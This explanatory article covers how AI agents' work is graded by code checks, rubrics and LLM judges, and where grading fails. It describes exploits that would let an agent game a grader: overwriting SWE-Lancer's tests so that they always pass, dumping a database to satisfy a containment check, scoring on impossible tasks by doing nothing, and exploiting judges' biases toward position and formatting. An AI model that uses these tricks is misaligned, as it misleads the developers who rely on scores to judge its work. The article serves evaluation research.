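# Scoring AI agents by whether their work looks right: heuristics, rubrics and LLM judges, and where they fail on hard problems

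## What it means to score work by how it looks

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or files. Most agents today consist of a language model and software that runs the model's tool calls and returns the results. Agents write code, prove theorems, build spreadsheets and draft reports. Developers grade this work for correctness to compare models, to choose what to release and often to train the next model. Agents produce far more work than experts have time to read, so software does much of the grading. A lot of that software checks for signs that usually accompany correct work, such as a complete structure or a confident explanation, without establishing that the work is correct. We call this impression-based scoring.

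Suppose someone asks an agent to value a company. The agent delivers a spreadsheet with the right tabs, clear labels and two tidy charts. It uses discounted cash flow, a standard method that forecasts the cash the company will generate, converts each future sum to its value today, and adds up the results. The forecast covers five years, with cash flows of $30, $36, $42, $50 and $60 million and a discount rate of 10% a year. The terminal value covers everything after that, by assuming the fifth year's cash flow grows by 2% a year for ever. But the terminal value formula points one column too far to the left, at the fourth year's $50 million, so the valuation comes out at $556 million instead of $635 million. Nothing looks odd, because $556 million is a believable price for such a company.

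Real workbooks fail in much the same way. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on 101 financial modelling tasks. One task requires a four-step valuation, and an agent that skips any step still gets a plausible number. Using Excel's own present-value function without adjustment also gives the wrong value, because it values the cash flows at a date 201 days earlier than the task requires. On the harder tasks, the agents' workbooks were still complete and well structured, but the financial models in them were wrong more often. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which an agent wrote its formulas from general financial knowledge and never checked which rows and columns they pointed to. Nearly every formula made sense as finance, but only about 4% of the cells were correct.

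### What there is to grade, and what an expert costs

The deliverable is what the agent hands over, such as a proof, a report, a spreadsheet or a changed codebase. The trajectory is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results and screenshots. A grader can look at either, or at the state of the environment after the run. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, gives the example of an agent whose last message says a flight has been booked. That message is part of the trajectory, but the customer has a seat only if the reservation exists in the database.

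Checking such work by hand takes a long time. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks of the kind that junior investment bankers do, each of which took bankers five hours on average and up to 21. An agent's trajectory on a single task could include as many as 539 calls to a language model. Grading is usually quicker than doing the work, but it is still slow. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts spent over an hour on each comparison of deliverables. Expert time can also be expensive, and *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of an oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour.

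Budgets therefore limit how much anyone can check. For *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had bankers grade agents' work on 24 of the 100 BankerToolBench tasks, the most their budget allowed. Two bankers separately judged each of 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. A grader built on Gemini 3 Flash then judged the same criteria for $9.81 in model fees, about 0.4 cents each.

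### Three ways to grade without an expert

A heuristic check is a rule in code that tests for a sign of success, such as a keyword, a format or a passing test. The workbook with the invented valuation would pass a heuristic check that might test only that the file opens, the expected tabs exist and no cell shows an error.

An LLM judge, often called a verifier in papers on agents, is a language model prompted to grade another model's output. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the basic form as a judge that takes a piece of work and supplied context, such as grading instructions or a reference answer, and returns a verdict. Given the valuation, it could recognise the method and comment sensibly on the 10% discount rate. To catch the mistake, it would have to trace the terminal-value formula back to the cell it points to, which it cannot do if it receives the displayed numbers without the formulas.

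A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted. A grader, often an LLM judge, marks each one met or unmet, and a formula combines the marks into a score. Suppose the rubric for the valuation has 20 equally weighted criteria, and the workbook meets "states the discount rate" and "includes a terminal value" but would fail "the terminal value uses the final year's cash flow". The workbook scores 95% if the rubric includes that last criterion and the grader checks it properly, but 100% if nobody thought to include it.

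None of these methods has to rely on appearances. Code can compare the $556 million with a reference answer, a solution that the graders accept as correct, and reject it. An LLM judge with a spreadsheet program can recompute the valuation. Scoring is impression-based when the grader checks only for signs of good work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) gives the example of ROUGE, an old measure for summaries that counts the words and phrases shared with a reference text, so a summary with the wrong date can still score highly.

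LLM judges can also score work by how it looks, even when they are given the correct answer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis when it graded AI-written answers to the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. Its marks for style and language were close to the human examiners' marks. On substance, it missed many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the examiners listed, and it scored the answers much too generously. GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so the gap may be different for current judges.

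### Finding a solution and checking one

People call a task hard either because a solution is hard to find or because it is hard to check. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computing, but anyone can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Anthropic points to BrowseComp, a test of web research whose answers take a long time to find but little time to verify.

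*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) connects this to P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science, which asks roughly whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Anyone with a reliable check can find solutions by proposing candidates and testing them one by one. How much harder finding a solution is than checking one then depends on how long the search takes.

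*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one, because a solver needs only one right answer while a checker has to judge every borderline case. Its example concerns networks of points and links. It is easy to produce two networks with different structures by giving one of them an extra link. But no known method is guaranteed to determine quickly whether two large networks drawn by someone else have the same structure.

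Professional work often falls between these cases. One MBABench-2.0 task asks for a company's financial statements for every day of ten years, and the three statements have to agree on all 3,653 days. No single requirement is difficult, but the agent has to meet all of them at once across thousands of linked days. Code can check the final figures instantly if there is a reference answer, but otherwise a reviewer has to retrace the formulas, which may take almost as much work as rebuilding the model. Most work that people want from an agent has no reference answer, because if they had one they would not need the agent. A grader without time to retrace the work has to estimate its quality instead. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that choosing outputs by such an estimate raises their expected quality but does not guarantee that any one of them is correct.

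### Counting a grader's mistakes

Researchers measure a grader by comparing its verdicts with the ground truth, which is the best available verdict on whether the work is correct. The ground truth may come from experts, from running the code or from a formal proof. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts examine 100 valuations and find 80 correct and 20 wrong. An LLM judge then grades the same 100.

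| | Judge passes it | Judge fails it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work | 76 | 4 (false fails) | 80 |
| Wrong work | 8 (false passes) | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all outputs that are correct, here 80%. The other measures are calculated from the counts. The last column adds a useless judge that passes everything.

| Measure | Calculation for the judge above | Result | Judge that passes everything |
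|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that are right | (76 + 12) / 100 | 88% | 80% |
| False pass rate: share of wrong work that passes | 8 / 20 | 40% | 100% |
| False fail rate: share of correct work that fails | 4 / 80 | 5% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy: average of accuracy on correct and on wrong work | (95% + 60%) / 2 | 77.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa: agreement beyond chance | (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) | 0.59 | 0 |

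Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible. *AdversaBench* (2026) gives the formula as (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected if both graders voted independently at their usual rates. The judge passes 84% of the work and the experts pass 80%, so by chance they would both pass 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2% of it and both fail 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2%, which makes Pe 70.4%. By a common convention, kappa values above 0.8 count as strong agreement and those from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate.

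The useless judge reaches 80% accuracy because most of the work happens to be good. The same happens with real data. Experts marked 66.3% of the banking criteria in Dücker and colleagues as met, so a grader that always answers "met" is right 66.3% of the time and never finds a fault. Accuracy can also rank two useful judges in the wrong order. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which broke a safety rule. One judge missed 24% of the violations and the other missed 43%. The laxer judge had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms about the many harmless responses. The stricter judge had the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%.

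Kappa corrects for chance, but it shifts with the base rate. If 98% of the valuations are correct and the invented judge's two error rates stay the same, its accuracy rises to 94% while its kappa drops to 0.27. Its balanced accuracy stays at 77.5%, and this stability is the main argument Collot and colleagues make for using that measure. But balanced accuracy treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, and a bank about to act on a valuation may reasonably disagree. The false pass rate is the better measure for that purpose.

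Published figures often give only raw agreement, which can make a judge look better than it is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with the reference labels 84.9% of the time. Some of the difference between those two figures is only a matter of scale, since kappa is zero when agreement is at chance level, but a reader who sees only "85% agreement" will probably overestimate the judge.

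A grader's overall accuracy can hide how often it passes criteria that the work doesn't meet. The grader built by Dücker and colleagues was 91% accurate and passed 14% of the criteria that experts had marked unmet. An earlier design running on the same model was 82% accurate but passed 36% of them.

### The case for automatic grading

Cost and speed are good reasons to grade this way. A developer who changes an agent every day cannot wait for a panel of bankers to grade each version, and El Filali and Bedar conclude that expert grading is better suited to calibrating cheaper methods than to continuous use. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes having a model rate everything and experts rate a carefully chosen part.

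Many tasks also have no single right answer. A good client pitch can take many forms, and code that looks for one fixed pattern will reject most of them. An LLM judge can follow plain-language instructions and accept any version that satisfies them, though it has biases, such as a tendency to rate longer answers higher.

Experts are an imperfect standard because they disagree with one another. In *GDPval*, experts comparing deliverables agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an experimental automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. On the banking tasks of Lau and colleagues, a Gemini 3 Flash judge matched human verdicts on 88.2% of criteria, while the bankers matched each other on 84.6%. Agreement is higher when the criteria are plain facts. In *MKA* (2026), whose rubrics cover facts such as computed values and required fields, the automatic grader agreed with experts 96.2%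 of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 99.8% of the time.

A judge can be right on most verdicts and still let a fair amount of bad work through. Poeltl and colleagues had experts check 1,152 verdicts by their judge, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and 96.4% were correct. The judge wrongly flagged 1.8% of the criteria that workbooks met and missed 11.1% of the violations. Partly for that reason, the researchers describe their pass rates, 16% for the best agent, as an upper bound on the share of acceptable workbooks.

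## Checks written as code, and when they test only the surface

A check written as code nearly always gives the same result on the same work, costs almost nothing to run and does not score an answer higher for sounding confident. But it tests only what somebody specified, which may be the result the user wanted or only something that usually comes with it. Checks in agent benchmarks range from searching for a word to verifying a formal proof, and a pass is much stronger evidence that the work is right in some cases than in others.

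### Matching words and formats

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a stored string. Exact match passes the answer if the two are identical, and containment passes it if the string appears anywhere in the answer. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared both with human judgments of 141 answers to factual questions. Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones, a false fail rate of 42%. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and in other cases the list of accepted answers was incomplete or partly wrong. Containment rejected only 19 correct answers but accepted two wrong ones.

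A containment check is easier to pass without knowing the answer. A search for "refundable" succeeds on "not refundable", and an agent that lists every possible answer will include the right one somewhere. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten widely used agent benchmarks and found the second problem in τ-bench, which tests agents as customer-service staff for an airline and a shop. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the check looked for text copied word for word from the database, so an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

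A format or schema check tests the shape of a file or message, such as whether the required fields are there and whether the price is a number. The faulty valuation workbook would pass. Format checks can also fail correct work when the agent has no way of knowing the required format. Zhu and colleagues mention that scoring code for MATH, a set of mathematics problems, requires the answer to start with "Answer:". They also cite earlier work in which such hidden assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. El Filali and Bedar describe the same problem with file paths. If the task doesn't say where to save a file and the grader looks in only one place, the score partly measures how well the agent guesses.

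### Comparing the final state

When a task changes a database or files, a check can compare their state after the run with a stored copy of the expected state. This works well for a flight booking, but not when an agent can reach the expected state without doing the task.

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks for a ticket change that the airline's rules don't allow, and a good agent looks up the ticket, reads the rules and declines. Declining leaves the database unchanged, so the check passes any run that does the same, even if the agent never looked up the ticket or read the rules. These tasks make up 38% of the airline set. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty replies, and it scored 38% on that set, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%. Any benchmark could report a do-nothing agent's score next to the others, since running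 one takes little effort.

The same audit found a subtler mistake in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites. In one type of attack, the agent tells the database to pause if some condition is true, then uses the response time to infer whether the condition is true. CVE-Bench counted the attack as successful if SLEEP, the pause command, appeared in the database log. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in its query, even if the database never paused. This overstated performance by 32.5%.

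State checks can also go out of date. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. By the time of the audit, changes to the sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, because the checks relied on page elements that no longer existed. As a result, a leading open-source agent scored 28 percentage points too low on that section.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had checks that did not reliably show whether the agent had succeeded. Seven had flawed tasks, such as ones with shortcuts or ones that no agent could complete.

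### Running the code

After the agent finishes, unit tests call parts of the codebase with fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The work passes if every comparison succeeds. This is much better evidence than a keyword match because the tests run the code, but they cover only the inputs that somebody chose. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of coding agents, contains 500 real issues from open-source projects, and people vetted its tests. Even so, Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which incorrect patches (proposed code changes) passed on 5.2% of the tasks. They report that errors of this kind made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

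Fuzz testing, which generates inputs at random, covers more cases but can still miss the important ones. In KernelBench, agents write fast code for graphics chips, and the benchmark compares the code's output with that of a trusted version. The random inputs varied in their values but never in their shape or how they were stored in memory. Code that would have failed on other shapes therefore passed, and the benchmark overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. Sometimes random inputs test nothing. For example, a common function called ReLU returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero will pass any number of tests with negative inputs.

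Tests also prove nothing if the agent can rewrite them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but anyone could list and overwrite the contents without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes, such as a check that 1 equals 1, and score 100% without completing any task.

Tests written for one purpose often work badly for another, even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and the pass rate of frontier models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 for closer review. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged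 task and judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall.

Some of these tests were too strict and failed working solutions over details that the task never mentioned. *Introducing FrontierCode*, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, gives the examples of an exact error message and a function name. Other tests covered so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix would pass. The engineers judged this to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI explains that developers originally wrote many of the tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests weren't designed to accept every valid solution. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% of them must have passed some of the broken ones, either because the tests were lax or because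 it guessed or remembered the unstated requirements. OpenAI has now withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use SWE-Bench Pro.

### Code that passes and code that maintainers accept

Maintainers of open-source projects decide whether to merge each proposed change into the main codebase, and they care about more than whether it runs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has twice compared the maintainers' standard with test results.

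The earlier comparison, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours each on average. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and found none that a project could merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test. One still got the core function wrong, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that each passing patch would need another 26 minutes of human work on average. The sample was very small, and the reviewers were not the projects' own maintainers.

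METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is larger and fixes the second problem. Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 tasks, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which the agents had not been told to write.

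Maintainers disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68%. METR then divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for this inconsistency. The tests rarely failed valid patches. When maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks, they found a valid patch in only one task.

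This gap is wider than the tests' false pass rate, because many of the rejected patches did what the issue asked. Some had bugs or broke other parts of the project, but maintainers turned down others for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. Those last two faults matter much more to people who will maintain the code for years than to someone who needs a script to run once. METR also notes that each agent had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. Newer models may do better, and METR expects better prompting would solve many of the remaining problems.

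Cognition has since built a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainers' standard. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it grades each patch with tests hidden from the agent and a rubric written by maintainers that covers style and project conventions as well as correct behaviour. Cognition reports that FrontierCode gives 81% fewer wrong verdicts than other leading benchmarks.

### When the reference answer is wrong

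The next kind of check compares the agent's final answer with a reference answer and passes the work if they agree. This is simple for numbers, but physicists often express results as formulas, which can take many equivalent forms and use different symbols for the same quantity. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, faced this difficulty when they collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. They decided that using an LLM judge to translate each answer into standard notation would introduce errors of its own, so they added specific values to the problems to make the answers numbers that an agent could not easily guess. One problem concerns axions, hypothetical particles that can turn into light inside a solid. Its answer was originally a general formula for the rate. The final version fixes the properties of the solid, and the answer is the rate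 for two axion masses.

Even with numerical answers, some of the first verdicts were wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seemed to have made mistakes on several problems, but when the researchers consulted the physicists who had contributed those problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these, Astra's answer was right in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50. A separate review found two problems that left a convention open, so the researchers changed the answer key to accept each convention the agents had used.

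A wrong key can also pass wrong work if the agent makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key. This error is harder to discover because people rarely re-examine an answer that matches.

Errors in the answer key matter more as agents get better. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and that the agent's mistakes are independent of the key's. An agent that can solve half the problems will be marked wrong on about 52 out of 100, and in only two or three of those will the agent be right and the key wrong. An agent that can solve 95% will be marked wrong on about ten, and it will be right on nearly half of those. A benchmark that is adequate for weak agents may therefore be a poor guide to the mistakes of strong ones.

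Physics benchmarks may already have reached this point. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded frontier models' work on six benchmarks and found flaws in every one, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the error cases they audited. The published scores had substantially understated what the models could do.

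Lists of factual answers have similar gaps, and some go out of date. Feng and colleagues studied EVOUNA, a collection of AI answers to general-knowledge questions with labels based on reference lists. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labelled incorrect are factually correct, while about 4% of those labelled correct are wrong. Giving an LLM judge the same lists doesn't solve the problem. On 26 correct answers that the dataset had labelled wrong, judges given only the references gave average scores of about 0.3 out of 1, while judges also given facts retrieved for the question gave between 0.65 and 0.78.

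### Judges that overrule the reference

An LLM judge with a reference answer can accept paraphrases that exact match would reject, but its verdict also depends on what the model learned in training, which sometimes outweighs the reference. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges by replacing the reference answers in four sets of factual questions with false ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, for instance, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges were told to grade against the reference they received, so they should have accepted answers that matched the false reference and rejected the true ones. Half the answers matched the reference, so a judge that always gave the same verdict would be right 50% of the time.

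The drop was largest for most models on SciQ, a set of science questions. These are the results for five of the judges when the false reference was a random answer of the same type, such as another person's name:

| Judge | Accuracy with the original reference | Accuracy with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
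| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges did worst on answers that matched the false reference, which they often marked wrong. They could follow the instructions when the reference did not conflict with their own answer. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared when the researchers used the judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones, and the usual prompt changes, such as adding worked examples or more detailed instructions, did not solve the problem. The small drop for GPT-5 suggests that the problem has become much less serious in recent models, although the study tested none newer than GPT-5.

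A judge that ignores a false reference might reach the right verdict when the answer key is faulty, like the first version of TheoPhysEval's, but a reference can also conflict with a model's training because it is newer. In July 2026 a mathematician used an AI model to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a notorious problem in algebra. A couple of days later Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open. Claude wasn't grading anything, but a judge with the same outdated knowledge might well reject a correct answer about the conjecture, even when given an up-to-date reference. A string comparison would accept that answer if it matched the reference.

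### A solution that anyone can check

Nobody needs a reference answer to check the counterexample itself. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps, which take several numbers and use polynomials to turn them into the same number of new ones. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches or shrinks volume around each point. Wherever the determinant is not zero, the map is reversible nearby: within a small enough region, the output determines the input. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the whole map is reversible, and the reverse map is also a polynomial one. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find this map in three dimensions:

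F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

As Cook explains, a tedious but simple calculation gives a determinant of −2 everywhere. The other step is to find two inputs with the same output. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0) almost immediately. For the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. The map is therefore not reversible, and the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in every higher dimension, because adding variables and leaving them unchanged gives a counterexample there too. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

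Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the formula is extremely quick to verify but appears to be a miracle. For polynomials of this degree, the determinant could have 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, and all of them must be zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could have found the map by brute force. The check does not depend on how Alpöge found the map or on whether the checker could have found it.

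### What a proof checker settles

Most theorems have no test as short as this, but a program can still check a proof exactly if someone writes it in a formal language. Proof checkers such as Lean and Isabelle take a precise statement and a proof, and accept the proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs is one of the best uses of language models. If a model makes up a step, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. The checker is a small program that is itself verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. It also rejects some correct work, such as a sound argument in ordinary prose or a formal proof with an obvious step missing. A person or a model therefore has to grade proofs written in ordinary language.

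A proof checker can determine whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement matches what its author meant. A reader of Cook's post commented that the condition in the conjecture should say "Jacobian determinant", not just "Jacobian", which can also mean the grid of derivatives used to calculate the determinant. In a formal statement, this slip would produce a different problem. If the condition were only that the grid is constant and not entirely zero, the map that sends (x, y, z) to (x, 0, 0) would be a counterexample. A proof checker would correctly accept this counterexample, although it does not refute the real conjecture.

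People who formalise a result therefore have to do the main calculation and also prove that their definitions fit together. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked Alpöge's map in Isabelle. Part of their proof shows that the entries in the formal Jacobian are the right ones for this map. Without that part, they could have proved that some matrix of polynomials has determinant −2 but nothing about the map.

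Software proofs have the same limitation. Kleppmann would choose AI-written code with a proof of correctness over handwritten code without one. But the proof covers only the properties and inputs in the specification, the formal statement of what the program should do. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A proof that a program cannot crash on files up to one megabyte doesn't show what happens with larger files or whether the results for smaller ones are right. In the company valuation, a proof that the terminal value always uses the last year of the forecast would have caught the $79 million error, but a proof could not establish that 2% is a sensible growth rate for the company.

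## How a language model grades an answer, and what happens when it cannot solve the problem

Most answers come without a formal proof or a complete set of tests, so developers often have an LLM judge grade them. The judge can read almost any answer and nearly always gives a verdict, even on problems it could not have solved.

### One judgement, from prompt to verdict

*Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers documentation, describes a judge as a language model, its settings, a system prompt and a grading prompt. The system prompt gives the model its role, and the grading prompt contains the criteria and the work to be graded. *Build an expert judge*, from the same documentation, recommends giving the model the role of a strict expert, the same rubric that human experts used, and a few answers that they have already graded. It also recommends a temperature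 of zero, which minimizes chance in the model's choice of words so that its verdicts vary as little as possible.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what a judge may have to grade. The question asks how many bits a noisy channel can carry if its output power is at most 2 and its noise power is 1. The standard formula is ½ log₂(1 + S/N), where S is the signal power and N is the noise power. One answer uses 2 for S and gets ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. But the output power includes the noise, so the signal power can be at most 1. The other answer correctly uses 1 for S and gets ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. Both answers use the right formula and show their working, so the judge has to notice that the question limits the output power rather than the signal power.

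In single grading, the judge sees the question and one answer, and returns either a pass or fail, or a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers and picks the better one. This is useful for comparing models, but an answer can win even if both are wrong. The developer may also give the judge a reference answer. Here the reference would be 0.5 bits, and the judge would only have to compare two numbers.

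Depending on the prompt, the judge model either gives only a verdict or first writes out reasoning that it can use in producing the verdict. The prompt for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, instructs the judge to write its own answer, analyse the two candidates and then decide. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a version with five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The judge compares the answers on each criterion, briefly justifies each comparison, and considers how much each criterion should count for this kind of question. It then gives one of five labels, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Software extracts the label and records no preference if it can't find one.

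Several companies, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, now sell models that return verdicts without a written explanation. Mynavi News' *Google、判断・分類向け「Gemini Decisions API」公開 1リクエストで最大1,000問* (2026) describes Google's, released in November 2026, which answers up to 1,000 questions about the same input in one request. Users can request the probability that a condition holds, a choice between up to 255 options, or a score on a scale with a description of each level. Every answer comes with a confidence between 0 and 1. The response takes about a fifth of a second, which leaves almost no time to work through a difficult problem.

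### Agreement with people

The use of LLM judges goes back to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with pairs of AI answers. They tested LLM judges by measuring how often the judges and people preferred the same answer. The version of MT-Bench in *Reliability without Validity* has 2,391 comparisons between answers, all judged by human experts.

A judge's agreement with people is good evidence that it can tell which answer people like. Tan and colleagues give the example of two correct definitions of a bomb, one a single sentence and the other longer and more detailed. Which is better depends on what the reader wants. On the channel question, however, a person who doesn't know the subject could easily prefer the wrong answer. Tan and colleagues argue that people under time pressure often choose the longer or more plausible answer when a problem is hard.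 They propose that a judge first check whether each answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and compare style only if both answers pass both tests.

A model can get better at judging correctness while its agreement with people barely changes. *Reliability without Validity* tested three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. Their agreement with people on MT-Bench was almost the same, with a kappa between 0.45 and 0.46. On JudgeBench, where each pair has one objectively right answer and one wrong answer, kappa rose from 0.31 to 0.49 to 0.61. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench.

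*Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, still requires a judge to agree consistently with human judgement on 30 to 50 examples before it is considered ready. Agreement is a reasonable test for matters of taste, such as whether a slogan suits a brand. But if 90% of 50 examples are good, only five test whether the judge can recognise a bad one.

### Order, length, style and family

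Researchers have measured several factors that change a judge's verdict without changing whether the answer is correct, including the order in which the judge sees two answers. *Reliability without Validity* showed judges each pair in both orders, so a judge with no preference for a position would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, chose one position about 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 did so 58% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so just over 50% of the time.

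Swapping the order of the answers reveals this bias, but repeating the same judgement does not. Qwen 3 8B had the most repeatable verdicts of the judges in the study because it kept favouring the same position. Among the 16 judges tested with swapped answers, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 13% and 38%. Judges seem to rely more on position when they cannot tell which answer is right, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on the harder JudgeBench pairs.

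The evidence on whether judges prefer longer answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict for any of its 21 judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. On a scale where 0 means no preference, Llama and two Gemini models favoured the longer answer by 0.24 to 0.44, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. Ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, which may hide a preference for length that shows up in controlled pairs. When one answer broke off early, the judges preferred the complete one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they were not simply counting words.

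Style had a larger effect than order in the same study. All five judges had a style bias, between 0.10 and 0.76, which mostly favoured headings, bullet points and similar formatting over plain prose, while the bias from order was at most 0.04. An agent may therefore gain more from some judges by formatting its answer neatly than by having it come first.

Judges may also favour their own answers. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve the high marks it gives them. *Play Favorites* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing nine judges' marks with expert ratings of more than 5,000 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than their quality justified, and did the same for answers from other models in their families. Both models are old, and the size of the effect may be different today.

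To address these problems, Google recommended in October 2026 that developers score the same output several times, compare the judge with human experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and run at least two different models (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). It also recommended giving each criterion to a separate judge to limit the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others.

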